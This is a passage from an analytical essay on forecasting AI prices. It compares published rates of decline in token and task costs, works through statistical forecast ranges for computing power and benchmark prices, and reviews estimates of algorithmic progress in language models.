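| Cottier and colleagues, slowest milestone | Tokens, cheapest model above a score | 2023–2025 | 9 | 89% | −2.20 |
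| Cottier and colleagues, GPT-4's level in science | Tokens, cheapest model above a score | 2023–2025 | 40 | 97.5% | −3.69 |
| Cottier and colleagues, fastest milestone | Tokens, cheapest model above a score | 2023–2025 | 900 | 99.9% | −6.80 |
| Erol and colleagues, two mathematics tests | One correct answer | To early 2025 | 3.2 and 24.5 | 69% and 96% | −1.17 and −3.20 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, main result | Whole benchmark, frontier models | April 2024–November 2025 | 5 to 10 | 80% to 90% | −1.61 to −2.30 |
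| Emberson and Roodman | Benchmark question, cheapest route | Since 2023 | 13 | 92% | −2.56 |
| CatalystNeuro | Task at fixed capability | Year to August 2026 | 30 | 97% | −3.40 |
| OECD | Quality-adjusted index, several kinds of model | March 2023–January 2025 | 2.4 | 58% | −0.88 |
| Zhu, matched-model | Tokens, existing models | January 2025–July 2026 | 1.07 | 7% | −0.07 |
| Zhu, hedonic, pre-specified | Tokens, all benchmarked models | January 2025–July 2026 | 1.7 | 40% | −0.51 |
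| Zhu, hedonic, full range | Tokens, all benchmarked models | January 2025–July 2026 | 1.4 to 2.4 | 29% to 59% | −0.34 to −0.89 |
| Zhu, cheapest capable models | Tokens, two capability thresholds | January 2025–July 2026 | 1.6 and 2.3 | 37% and 57% | −0.46 and −0.84 |

Zhu's data show most clearly how the rate of decline depends on the period measured. His index fell at a rate of 0.88 a year in 2025, but the rate is only 0.51 if the first seven months of 2026 are included, because the decline paused. The OECD's rate of 0.88 comes from an earlier period with no such pause. Cottier and colleagues' data also include the market's early years, when prices may have fallen unusually fast.

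The measured price decline also depends on which models are included. In Gundlach and colleagues' data, including all models instead of only frontier models almost halves the decline, with the same period and unit. The frontier rate suits a customer who always switches to the best offer, whereas the broader rate is closer to the change in list prices across the market.

These differences don't explain the largest gap in the table. Zhu also tracked the cheapest model above a capability threshold, which is close to Epoch AI's approach, and still found a decline of only 0.46 or 0.84 a year. Emberson and Roodman's data cover most of the same months, and the cost in their science-questions example fell 725-fold over almost exactly Zhu's window. One remaining explanation is that Zhu's thresholds apply to a composite of many benchmarks, which gives less credit to a cheap model that excels at one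 test. The other is that Emberson and Roodman measure the cost of an answer, and newer models may need far fewer tokens to give one.

### Price per token or price per task

Customers want finished work, so the price of a task is in principle a better unit than the price of a token. People who make this argument often assume that the price per task falls more slowly, because newer models use more reasoning tokens per task. Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI faces pricing reckoning as token volume explodes 25-fold* (2026) reports an example. When Anthropic replaced its Fable 5 model with Fable 5.1, it made one kind of input 75% cheaper, but the average cost of a task on Artificial Analysis's tests rose from $3.14 to $3.69.

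But that comparison doesn't hold quality constant. The newest models are usually both better and more expensive to run. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running frontier models rose 3-fold to 18-fold a year, while the cost of reaching any fixed score fell. The philosopher Toby Ord argued that capability gained through longer reasoning has to be paid for again with every use. Epoch AI replied that this cost is real but falls quickly for a given level of capability.

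At a fixed score, counting the tokens used can even make the measured decline faster. GPT-5.6 Luna answered the science questions for about 0.04 cents each, which buys fewer than 400 output tokens at $1.20 per million. Reasoning models often use thousands on such a question. If the older model did too, a good part of the 725-fold fall came from shorter answers, which a per-token price index would not capture.

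Zhu tried to settle the question by calculating a price per completed task, but his data were inadequate. Of the three versions of his index, one rose by 0.31 a year, another rose by 0.79 and the third fell by 0.48, and every interval included zero. The main problem was that Artificial Analysis had measured each model's token use only once, in the summer of 2026. Zhu had to apply that number to all earlier months, so he couldn't observe a model using fewer tokens over time.

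He has withdrawn the result on tasks from his August version and now says only that the data do not establish a decline. This isn't evidence against Emberson and Roodman's 13-fold rate, because that rate comes from 87 models that were at some point the cheapest way to reach a score in their data, and his series include only 14 of them.

A more serious objection is that benchmark questions are not typical work. A commenter on Roodman and Bye's post pointed out that a business using AI for open-ended tasks also pays for failed attempts, software to check the output and a person to approve it. The cost of that person's time does not fall 13-fold a year, so, like the cost of memory bandwidth, it would eventually make up most of the total. If half of the cost of a $100 job is AI and half is human review, a 13-fold fall in the AI part cuts the total to $54 after one year, and even free AI would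 leave it at $50. No published series measures the cost of such work.

Another commenter, Nils Lehr, asked how much of the price decline investors are funding, since AI companies have sold services at a loss. Prices for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, offer a partial check, because competing hosts can't charge much more than their costs for long and have less reason than a developer to sell at a loss. Gundlach and colleagues' estimates imply that these prices fell about fourfold a year, roughly threefold from better algorithms and the rest from cheaper hardware. Changes in margins probably explain some of the remaining decline, but most of the total decline, measured in logarithms, seems to be a real reduction in cost.

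The cost of reaching a fixed score is therefore the best available unit for forecasting, provided the forecaster accounts for how long ago models first reached that score. Emberson and Roodman's figures imply a drift of about −4.3 for a score that models have just reached and −1.5 for one they reached two years ago. Someone budgeting for a service that today's cheap models can already provide should start from −1.5.

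## A worked forecast of AI prices

A drift such as −1.5 gives only the centre of a forecast. Farmer and Lafond's error formula gives the range around it, which for AI prices is often too wide to plan with. All the forecasts below are original calculations that combine published rates with this formula.

### Computing power to 2030

Hardware is the easier case. Epoch AI's newest series gives a drift of −0.40 for the inflation-adjusted price of computing power, and Epoch AI's comparison of a 2016 chip with a 2025 chip gives the same rate over nine years. The drift estimate uses only the first and last prices, so the comparison counts as nine yearly changes, but it can't be used to estimate volatility. Farmer and Lafond's two fits relating volatility to the speed of price change give volatilities of 0.26 and 0.32.

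Over five years the expected change in log price is −0.40 × 5 = −2.00, a 7.4-fold fall in price. With m = 9 and τ = 5, A is 5 + 25/9 = 7.78. Because K comes from other technologies, the 95% ranges use the normal distribution's multiplier of 1.96. This multiplier treats K as exact, so the ranges are somewhat too narrow.

| Volatility K | Range after five years, independent shocks (own calculation) | Range with θ = 0.63 (own calculation) |
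|---|---|---|
| 0.26 (log-log fit) | 1.8-fold to 31-fold fall | 1.2-fold to 47-fold fall |
| 0.32 (linear fit) | 1.3-fold to 43-fold fall | 35% rise to 74-fold fall |

The median forecast is that computing power that cost $1 million at the end of 2025 will cost about $135,000 at the end of 2030. With the smaller volatility and the correction for correlated shocks, the range runs from $21,000 to $870,000. The chance that computing power will be no cheaper by then is between 2% and 4%, depending on the volatility. The forecast is usable, and its range includes the price implied by the slower drift of −0.27 from the longest GPU record.

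The forecast depends on the nine-year comparison. Using only Epoch AI's sales data, which contain two yearly changes, would raise A to 17.5. Even with the smaller volatility and independent shocks, the range would then run from a 16% price rise to a 63-fold fall.

The forecast also covers only arithmetic. According to a data insight listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the world's capacity for agentic inference (running models that carry out long tasks in many steps) grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew only 2.6-fold. If both figures describe the same stock of chips, growth in the number of chips affects both equally, so the average chip's capacity for agentic inference grew by a factor 1.8 times as large as its computing capacity did. The difference is 0.57 in natural logarithms, which is more than the forecast's yearly drift.

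### AI prices one year ahead

Emberson and Roodman's 13-fold yearly fall in the cost of a benchmark score is a drift of −2.56. The detailed price data start in 2023, so the record has about three yearly changes. Farmer and Lafond give the expected squared error, in units of the estimated volatility, as:

E[(error / K̂)²] = A × (m − 1) / (m − 3)

The fraction is 1.15 with 16 changes, 2 with five and 3 with four. With three changes the denominator is zero and the expected value is infinite. This is because three changes are sometimes nearly equal, which makes K̂ close to zero and an ordinary forecast error a huge multiple of it. Such cases are uncommon, but they occur often enough that the average squared error does not converge as more forecasts are included.

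A 95% range still exists, because it needs only the Student t multiplier, which is 4.303 for three changes. The alternative is to borrow the volatility, K, from past technologies. At a drift of −2.56, the log-log fit gives a K of about 1.0 and the linear fit about 2.0. In each case, A is 1 + 1/3 = 1.33.

| Volatility K | Multiplier | Range after one year (own calculation) | Cost of a question that costs 10 cents today |
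|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0, if estimated from the three changes | 4.303 | 11-fold rise to 1,900-fold fall | $1.11 to 0.005 cents |
| 1.0, borrowed (log-log fit) | 1.96 | 1.4-fold to 125-fold fall | 7.4 cents to 0.08 cents |
| 2.0, borrowed (linear fit) | 1.96 | 7-fold rise to 1,100-fold fall | 66 cents to 0.009 cents |

The median is 0.77 cents in every row. The chance of a price rise within the year is about 1% with the log-log fit and 13% with the linear fit.

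The data don't favour either fit at this speed. The fastest technology in them, DNA sequencing, had a drift of −0.84, and both fits are extrapolated to three times that rate. The linear fit's slope has a standard error of only 0.04, which would change K by about 0.1 here. The difference in K between the two fits is ten times as large, so the choice of curve matters far more in this case than the statistical error in either fit.

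For a one-year forecast from three changes, the correction for correlated shocks lowers A only slightly, from 1.33 to 1.23. A shock in the latest year shifts the estimated drift, and part of it carries over into the next year's change, so the two effects partly cancel.

The ranges become too wide to be useful at longer horizons. Before any such correction, the three-year forecast ranges from an 18-fold to a 270,000-fold fall in price if K is 1.0, and from a 6-fold rise to a 28-million-fold fall if K is 2.0.

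### Why monthly prices do not narrow the range

AI prices change often, so it is tempting to replace three yearly changes with 36 monthly ones. Suppose each year's shock is the sum of twelve independent monthly shocks, each with variance K²/12. The average of 36 monthly changes then has variance K²/(12 × 36). To turn a monthly drift into a yearly one, the forecaster multiplies it by 12, which multiplies the variance by 144:

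144 × K² / (12 × 36) = K²/3

Three yearly changes give the same variance. With a K of 1.0, the standard error of the drift is 0.58, so the true rate of decline could be anywhere from 4-fold to 40-fold a year. Halving that error would take twelve years of prices, however often they were recorded.

Monthly data do help estimate the volatility. With 36 changes, the multiplier drops from 4.303 to 2.03, and the expected squared error becomes finite. If the monthly data implied a yearly volatility of 1.0, the one-year range would be a 1.2-fold to 136-fold fall, almost the same as with the borrowed value. But this assumes that the monthly shocks are independent and regular, and a list price that stays unchanged for five months and then drops by 80% violates that assumption.

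### A test on the price index

Zhu's quality-adjusted index allows one small out-of-sample check. The index fell by 0.81 over the last eleven months of 2025. At that rate, it would have fallen by another 0.52 by July 2026. It rose by 0.05 instead, so the forecast missed by 0.57.

Judging the miss with the formula requires the monthly volatility. Zhu reports that the three largest monthly movements were −0.23 in September, −0.15 in February and −0.10 in May, which leaves a total of −0.33 for the other eight months of 2025. If the movement was the same in each of those eight months, the volatility would be 0.063 a month, the smallest value consistent with these figures. If none of the eight movements exceeded 0.10 in either direction, the volatility could be at most 0.098.

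With τ = 7 and m = 11, A is 7 + 49/11 = 11.45. The first three rows of the table use the Student t multiplier for ten degrees of freedom, 2.228. The last row uses 1.96, because its volatility comes from the log-log fit evaluated at the index's 2025 drift of −0.88 a year.

| Monthly volatility | Typical error | Miss as a multiple of it | 95% range for the seven months (own calculation) | Was the 5% rise inside? |
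|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.063, the minimum | 0.21 | 2.7 | 63% fall to 4% fall | No |
| 0.098, the likely maximum | 0.33 | 1.7 | 72% fall to 25% rise | Yes |
| 0.063, with θ = 0.63 | 0.28 | 2.0 | 68% fall to 11% rise | Yes |
| 0.134, borrowed | 0.45 | 1.2 | 75% fall to 45% rise | Yes |

The pause is therefore a borderline result. It contradicts the formula only if the other months of 2025 were unusually even and shocks are uncorrelated. The index also has measurement error, and at the lower end of Zhu's interval for 2026, prices fell by 0.19, which would be inside even the narrowest range. Splitting the record at the end of 2025 also makes a miss more likely than splitting it at a date chosen blindly, because anyone who picks that date already knows that a pause followed.

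The pause does not seem to come from Zhu's choice of regression window. His main index uses 13 months of prices at a time. With 25 months, the index rose at a rate of 0.06 a year from January to July 2026, with an interval from a fall of 0.33 to a rise of 0.48.

The formula passes the check, but only because its ranges are wide. A customer budgeting for those seven months would have learned that prices might fall by as much as two-thirds or rise by as much as a tenth.

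The index was also less volatile than the fitted relationship between the rate of price change and volatility predicts. Its volatility was between 0.22 and 0.34 a year, compared with predictions of 0.46 from the log-log fit and 0.69 from the linear fit. Averaging hundreds of listings smooths out individual price cuts, so the price of the cheapest capable model may be more volatile than the index.

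### The five conditions

**The constant-unit condition is partly met.** The questions in a benchmark stay the same, so a fixed score is a better unit than "a television". It is harder to establish that the score keeps the same meaning. One way to test for leaked questions is to compare models released before and after a benchmark's publication, but Zhu could not do this for seven of his ten anchor benchmarks because they are older than nearly all the models. Developers supplied 26% of his scores themselves, mostly on the older benchmarks that link the early part of the scale together. Discounts for bulk or repeated requests have also spread unevenly over the period, so a list price in 2026 is not quite comparable to one in 2024.

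**The steady drift condition is not met.** In Emberson and Roodman's figures, the decline slows from −4.3 a year for a newly reached score to −1.5 two years later. Quality-adjusted indexes have a separate problem, because the extra price of a more capable model can change. In an earlier version of his paper, Zhu found that one unit of capability raised the log price by 0.79 in his first regression windows but only 0.45 in later ones. If models kept improving at the same pace and their average price stayed the same, that change alone would slow the index's fall by more than 40%.

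**The lowest price does not meet the regular-shocks condition.** The lowest price so far at which any model has reached a given score can only stay the same or fall. The formula assumes a random walk, which can also rise, so it does not fit this series. Suppose the lowest price so far in five successive years is $10, $10, $2, $2 and $0.50. The yearly changes in the natural log of the price are 0, −1.61, 0 and −1.39, which give a drift of −0.75 and a volatility of 0.87. The formula's one-year range then runs from a 10-fold rise to a 47-fold fall, and it assigns a 25% probability to a rise, which is impossible.

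The price of models still on sale may rise, since sellers withdraw old models and raise prices. Tracking only those models would therefore fix the problem that half of the forecast range is impossible, but the price would still move in steps. OpenAI's 80% cut to GPT-5.6 Luna changed the log price by −1.61 in one day. With a yearly volatility of 1.0, that is nearly five monthly standard deviations from the average monthly change.

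The lowest price also depends on how many sellers there are. If log prices for equally good models follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the lowest of ten is on average 1.54 below the mean, and the lowest of a hundred is 2.51 below it. Going from ten sellers to a hundred therefore lowers the minimum price 2.6-fold, even though the typical price has not changed. Another tenfold increase in sellers would lower it only 2.1-fold. Customers benefit from these falls, but a forecaster who extrapolates them is assuming that the number of sellers will keep multiplying.

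**AI prices do not yet have enough history.** A price record that starts in 2023 will not contain four yearly changes, the fewest that Farmer and Lafond tested, until 2027. Even then, the expected squared error will be three times what it would be if the volatility were known. Their forecast errors kept shrinking as they lengthened the record to 16 changes, a length the AI record will reach in 2039.

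At the 13-fold rate, AI is outside the population of technologies used to test the methods, because no technology in the hindcasts improved even a third as fast. Zhu's index has a slower drift of −0.51, close to that of transistors, so it could belong to that population on speed alone. But it covers only 18 months, so it fails the history condition by a wider margin than the benchmark prices do.

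Computing power meets most of these conditions reasonably well, and its forecast range is sensible. AI prices at fixed performance fail at least three of them, so the ranges calculated for those prices show how little can be forecast from the price record and should not be read as real 95% ranges.

### Possible repairs

One way to make up for a short record is to pool several AI price series, as Farmer and Lafond pooled technologies. If n series have the same drift and volatility, and the correlation between their shocks is ρ, the variance of the pooled drift is:

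(K²/m) × [1 + (n − 1)ρ] / n

Five independent benchmarks would cut the standard error from 0.58 to 0.26. But the same model often has the lowest price on several benchmarks, so they aren't independent. With a correlation of 0.5, five benchmarks would cut the standard error only to 0.45, which is less of a reduction than two independent benchmarks would give.

The assumption of a common drift is doubtful too. Across tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering, Gundlach and colleagues found that prices fell about 5-fold to 10-fold a year, a difference of 0.69 in drift. Estimates also depend on the method. In the LessWrong post *Inference costs for hard coding tasks halve roughly every …*, the time for costs to halve on one coding benchmark is 2.4 times as long when the regression minimises errors in cost as when it minimises errors in time. Pooling is worthwhile when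 one method is applied to many scores, but pooling published rates would mix differences in measurement with differences in technology.

A second correction moves the estimated drift towards the drifts of past technologies, because an extreme rate from a short record is probably partly luck. The standard version averages the AI estimate with the mean drift of past technologies, weighting each by the inverse of its variance. The 53 technologies have an average drift of about −0.11 with a standard deviation of 0.15. With a K of 1.0, three years of AI prices get a weight of only about 6%, and the combined drift is −0.27, which is slower than Epoch AI's rate for hardware alone. Using only the five fastest technologies gives a combined drift of −0.73.

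Neither answer is credible. The result depends mostly on which past technologies the forecaster picks, and the calculation is inconsistent. It uses the volatility of a technology with a drift of −2.56 but yields an estimated drift of −0.73. A technology with a drift of −0.73 should have a volatility of 0.4 to 0.6. At that volatility, the observed fall would be more than five standard errors from −0.73. A prior distribution with a longer tail would pull the estimate less, but five fast technologies are too few to show how long the tail should be.

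A model with jumps fits the way AI prices move. In the simplest version, price cuts of equal size arrive at random, averaging λ a year, and the price stays constant between them. The yearly volatility is then the size of the drift divided by √λ. At the 13-fold rate, the borrowed volatility of 1.0 corresponds to between six and seven cuts a year, and 2.0 corresponds to fewer than two. This model never predicts an impossible rise. With two cuts a year, each of about 3.6-fold, it gives a 14% chance that the price will not change over the next year. It doesn't make the average rate any more certain, however, because three years would contain about six cuts, and the standard error of a count of six is about 40%.

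The most useful repair is to let the drift depend on how long ago models first reached the score. Many scores of different ages can then stand in for the long history that no single score has. If the drift of a new score slows linearly from −4.3 to −1.5 over two years and then stays there, the price falls about 1,600-fold in three years. At the initial rate, it would fall more than 400,000-fold. However, all the observations come from the same few years, and older scores are also easier, so a slowdown caused by easy tasks or a particular period in the market would look like an effect of age.

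For a score that models reached two years ago, the age-dependent drift gives a median price fall of 4.7-fold over the next year. With three years of data and the log-log volatility for that drift, 0.69, the range runs from almost no change to a 22-fold fall. The linear fit widens the range to between a 3-fold rise and a 70-fold fall. A customer can reasonably expect a model with that score to get cheaper, but should not sign a contract that is affordable only if the price falls by the median amount.

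## Estimates of algorithmic progress

When a price record is too short to forecast from, a forecaster can try to project its components separately. Hardware costs have a usable record. The other large component is algorithmic progress, the reduction in computation needed to reach a given level of performance. It does not appear in price lists, and estimates of it vary widely. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, puts the range at threefold to 60-fold a year. Compounded over three years, that becomes a range of 27-fold to 216,000-fold.

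### Effective compute

Chips have a recorded price when they are sold, but there is no similar record of how many operations it took each year to train a model to a given level of performance. To create one, researchers would need to train many models with each year's methods and find the smallest training run that reached the chosen score. Developers instead train a large model once, usually with more computation and newer methods than last time, so outsiders see only the combined effect of both changes. Many developers also keep the amount of computation secret.

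Researchers describe that result with effective compute, which is physical computation multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a base year:

E = F × G

F is the number of operations in the training run, and G is the efficiency gain. Suppose a developer used 10^24 operations in 2024 and 4 × 10^24 in 2025, while better methods cut the operations needed for any given score to a third. Then for the 2025 run, F is 4 × 10^24 and G is 3, so the run is equivalent to F × G = 12 × 10^24 operations with 2024 methods.

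An outsider has to infer G by estimating how many operations the 2024 methods would have needed to match the new model's score. If they would have needed 12 × 10^24, G is 3, and if 24 × 10^24, G is 6. Usually nobody ran the old methods at either size, so the estimate comes from a curve fitted to smaller models. Algorithmic progress is calculated as what remains after subtracting the estimated effect of scale, so any error in that estimate also affects the figure for algorithmic progress.

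### The early estimates

The first well-known estimate came from image recognition. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) tracked the computation needed to match AlexNet, an influential network from 2012. By 2019, the computation needed had fallen 44-fold, or about 1.7-fold a year. Hernandez and Brown warned that this figure could greatly understate progress because it leaves out the work that first makes a capability possible. If the old methods could not do a task at any practical size, the efficiency gain on that task is enormous and means little.

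A 2022 study of computer vision by Erdil and Besiroglu found faster progress. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* gives their result as 0.4 orders of magnitude, or 2.5-fold, a year, with an 80% interval from 1.8-fold to 6-fold.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which covers 2012 to 2023, is the standard historical source for language models. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) quotes the 2024 paper's estimate that the required computation halved every 8.4 months, with an interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a 2.7-fold fall a year, with an interval of 1.8-fold to 6.4-fold. The estimate covers only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, not the later training that turns it into an assistant or a reasoning model.

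The interval leaves out an important source of error because the statistical model assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any given date. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) found differences between developers of up to 61-fold in the computation needed for a given capability, but a shared improvement of only 7.5-fold over the whole period it covered.

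Such differences can bias the estimate in either direction. If the developers with the best methods also trained the largest models, the regression attributes gains from software to size. If developers with poor methods used extra computation to compensate, it understates the effect of size. Parker Whitfill has argued that the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower, according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. The essay, by one of the researchers behind the 2024 estimate, calls this "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

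### Three current estimates

The closest successor to the 2024 study uses benchmark scores instead of text prediction. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale. They then related each model's capability C to its training computation F:

C = k × ln(F) + b

Here k measures how much capability rises with computation, and b measures the quality of the methods and data. If b rises by Δb in a year, the computation needed to reach a fixed capability falls by a factor of e^(Δb/k).

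To estimate k, they needed models that differed in size but shared the same methods and data. They had enough information for only three families, all from Meta's Llama series, with four models each. The average k was 0.168. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 each year, so the computation needed fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

A small change in k makes a large difference. Ho and colleagues found that frontier capability rises by about 0.55 units a year. Suppose training computation grows 4.5-fold a year, which is 1.5 in natural logarithms. With a k of 0.17, growth in computation explains 0.26 of the 0.55 units and software the other 0.29, which implies a fall of about 5.7-fold a year. With a k of 0.12, software has to explain 0.37 units, and each unit is worth more computation, so the implied fall is 22-fold. Their own results for the three families show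 the same sensitivity:

| Family used to estimate k | k | Yearly fall in computation, most capable models | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.18 | 5-fold | 2 to 10 |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 4-fold | 1 to 10 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 20-fold | 7 to 50 |

The overall range is therefore 1-fold (no progress) to 50-fold. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but found no good reason to exclude it. When they tracked the models with the best methods at each date instead of the most capable models, the central estimate rose to 9-fold, with a range of 3-fold to 40-fold.

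Algorithmic progress in inference can also be estimated as a residual, starting from prices. *The Price of Progress*, by Gundlach and colleagues, takes the yearly fall in the cost of running frontier open-weight models on a benchmark and divides it by 1.43 to remove the effect of cheaper hardware. This leaves a 3.2-fold yearly fall on science questions (90% interval 1.5 to 6.8) and a 3.3-fold yearly fall on mathematics (1.4 to 7.9). Using Epoch AI's newest hardware rate of 1.49 would lower both figures only slightly. This method also counts anything else that changed prices, such as hosts making fuller use of their chips, as algorithmic progress.

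The estimates depend more on which models are included than on the hardware rate. When Gundlach and colleagues included open-weight models off the price-performance frontier, the figure for mathematics fell to 1.9. The figure for science questions fell to 0.85, which would mean models came to need slightly more computation for a given score, though the interval runs from 0.4 to 1.7.

The highest of the three estimates comes from the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) used models from 2023 to 2025 to estimate progress at 16-fold to 60-fold a year, but it measures something different from the other two.

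### Catching up and advancing the frontier

Once a developer has trained the first model with a given capability, others can usually match it with less computation. Catch-up progress is the rate at which the computation needed to reach that capability falls. Researchers can measure it using only release dates, scores and estimates of training computation.

Algorithmic progress at the frontier is the gain in the best models' capability that comes from better methods. To measure it, researchers need to know how much computation older methods would have needed to match today's best model. Training a model that capable with older methods would cost more than the new model did, so researchers extrapolate instead.

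Catching up can be faster for several reasons. Competitors learn that the goal is achievable, and sometimes how the leader achieved it. They can also train a small model on text that a stronger model wrote, a technique known as distillation. Epoch AI's essay gives an early example, DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the original BERT model's capabilities with 3% of the training computation. This saving depended on BERT already existing, so it doesn't show that anyone could have reached the capability with 3% of the computation from the start.

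MIRI's method resembles the search for the cheapest model above a score, but uses training computation instead of price. For each of 13 levels on Artificial Analysis's index of model ability, MIRI's post identified the models that had reached that level with less computation than any before them, then fitted a line through them. The median slope was a 16-fold reduction in computation a year. A weighted average, with weights chosen by judgement, was 57-fold.

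The slopes varied widely. At one capability level the computation required fell twofold a year, based on two models, and at another it fell 30,000-fold a year, based on six models released within seven months. The frontier at the second level starts with xAI's Grok 3. About a week later Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reached the same level with much less computation, by the available estimates. That drop reflects how much computation Grok 3 used rather than a week of algorithmic progress.

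In the comments on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a critic argued that the result depended on Grok 3 and Llama 3.1-405B. The author removed both and still got a median of 16-fold and a weighted average of 44-fold. The critic conceded the point but thought the method overestimated catch-up anyway, partly because developers of later models may have trained them more heavily for benchmarks. The median is the better figure because a single outlier has little effect on it.

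Two models from Alibaba's Qwen series give a simpler example. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, scored higher and took roughly a tenth of the computation to train, which is equivalent to a saving of about 40-fold a year. But the newer model reasons at length before answering, so it uses many more tokens and costs more to run. Without the later training, the two models were about equally capable. Some of the computation saved in training is therefore used at inference instead, which MIRI's estimate leaves out.

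The author's overall estimate was that the compute needed to train a model to a given capability falls 20-fold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200. In September 2025, the most efficient model to score 65 on the index had taken 3.8 × 10^24 operations to train. The author expected a model trained with about 1.9 × 10^23 to match that score by 29 September 2026. The critic forecast 3 × 10^23, a 13-fold fall, so the two disagreed much less about the outcome than about the method. Either forecast can be scored only if the index's scale stays the same, and the author expected the index's contents to change.

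### Removing one innovation at a time

All these estimates use models that developers trained for their own purposes. A more direct approach, called an ablation, is to remove individual innovations, retrain the model and measure the difference.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, used ablations to look for the source of the 22,000-fold gain that the 2024 study implies for 2012 to 2023. They began with a small Transformer, the network design behind most current language models. They changed its activation function, normalisation, word-position encoding, learning-rate schedule and optimiser one at a time, and measured the computation each version needed to reach a fixed prediction error.

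Most of the changes saved less than a factor of two. Multiplying the separate savings, including the switch to the Transformer from the older LSTM design, gave 21.7-fold. When the researchers tested all the changes together, the actual saving was 7.9-fold, because the innovations partly did the same work. They added published estimates for three improvements they had not tested:

7.9 × 2 (mixture of experts) × 3 (better data) × 1.6 (better tokenisers) ≈ 76

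A tokeniser splits text into tokens, and a mixture-of-experts model runs only some of its parts for each token. Even with both included, the total is about 290 times too small.

The researchers then trained both designs at a range of sizes, from 1.6 million to 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), which is tiny by current standards. As computation C increased, the part of the prediction error that training can remove shrank in proportion to C^−0.093 for the Transformer and C^−0.067 for the LSTM. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the Transformer to reach a loose error target and 29 times as much to reach a stricter one. The exponents imply that the Transformer's advantage grows in proportion to C^(0.093/0.067 − 1), or C^0.39, so each tenfold increase in computation multiplies it by about 2.4.

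Another change whose value depended on scale was a correction to the balance between model size and training data. Influential advice from 2020 had favoured larger models with too little data, and a study known as Chinchilla corrected it in 2022. The larger the training run, the more the old advice wasted. (It is unclear how many developers had followed it.)

Extrapolating to a typical large training run of 2023, with 1.3 × 10^22 operations, gives a 352-fold reduction in compute from the switch to Transformers, 3.7-fold from the Chinchilla correction and 2.6-fold from everything else. The combined reduction is about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year, which is within a factor of seven of the 22,000-fold estimate. On a logarithmic scale, Transformers and the Chinchilla correction account for 88% of the combined reduction.

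However, the extrapolation is very long, because the largest experiments used about a hundred-thousandth as much computation as the 2023 run. When the researchers changed the gap between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, holding the results at 10^16 operations fixed, the total ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. They also found little published work on how to scale LSTMs well, so better tuning might have narrowed the gap.

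The observational evidence suggests instead that gains from better algorithms depend little on scale. *Algorithmic progress in language models* tested whether the scaling exponents had changed over time and found that any change was negligible. However, that test looked for gradual change and might have missed a single switch of design. Training runs also grew as methods improved, so the effects of scale and better methods are hard to separate in the historical data. The experiments vary size and design independently, so they are better evidence that the gains depend on scale, but the total gains they imply for large models are rough estimates.

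Better data could also explain a good part of the unexplained gain. Epoch AI's essay suggests that better data accounts for most recent progress, because capabilities kept improving in a year when training computation hardly grew. Gains that depend on scale can't explain that improvement. Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on data.

### Why a yearly rate is not a constant unit

If savings depend on scale, a developer can appear to make algorithmic progress just by training larger models. For example, suppose a new method gives a tenfold saving in compute on a training run of 10^22 operations, and the saving doubles with every tenfold increase in size. A developer that moves up to 10^23 operations would then see a twentyfold saving, even if nobody had invented anything else.

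| Developer | First year's run | Saving over old method | Second year's run | Saving over old method | Measured progress in the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large, with a growing budget | 10^22 | 10-fold | 10^23 | 20-fold | 2-fold |
| Large, with a fixed budget | 10^22 | 10-fold | 10^22 | 10-fold | None |
| Small, with a fixed budget | 10^20 | 2.5-fold | 10^20 | 2.5-fold | None |

All three developers use the same method, but the first shows a doubling of efficiency in a year. If a chip shortage stopped its budget from growing, its measured progress would stop too. None of the developers shows any progress when measured against the new method instead of the old one.

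In Gundlach and colleagues' extrapolations, the rate of progress also depends on the baseline. The efficiency advantage of modern mixture-of-experts Transformers over an LSTM grew 63% a year as training runs grew, but their advantage over an ordinary Transformer stayed at twofold, a growth rate of zero. The rate depends just as much on scale. For a training run of 10^16 operations, progress from 2012 to 2023 may have been only about 20-fold, or 1.3-fold a year, compared with 2.1-fold a year for a large run.

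A rate of algorithmic progress has no meaning until someone specifies the size of the training run and the method used for comparison, and published estimates rarely give both. Ho and colleagues assume the same rate at every scale, and say they had too little data to test the assumption. Changes in the price of a material such as polystyrene are easier to measure, because a kilogram is the same unit for every buyer and in every year.

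This also affects forecasts that combine software and hardware progress, which usually multiply the two yearly falls as if they were independent. If software gains come from larger training runs, and cheaper chips make those runs affordable, a slowdown in hardware would reduce both. This dependence matters for arguments about how fast AI could improve without more chips. In Tadepalli's simulations of AI systems doing AI research, uncertainty about the rate of efficiency progress accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about whether progress would keep accelerating by itself. His model doesn't capture the dependence because it leaves out the computation needed for training and experiments.

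### Steady and sudden improvement in classical algorithms

Conventional algorithms, such as those for sorting a list or finding the shortest route, have a much longer history. *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (Sherry and Thompson, 2021) used 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers to trace 113 families of algorithms, each made up of algorithms that solve the same problem. About half the families improved little or not at all, while 14% improved by more than 1,000% a year on average.

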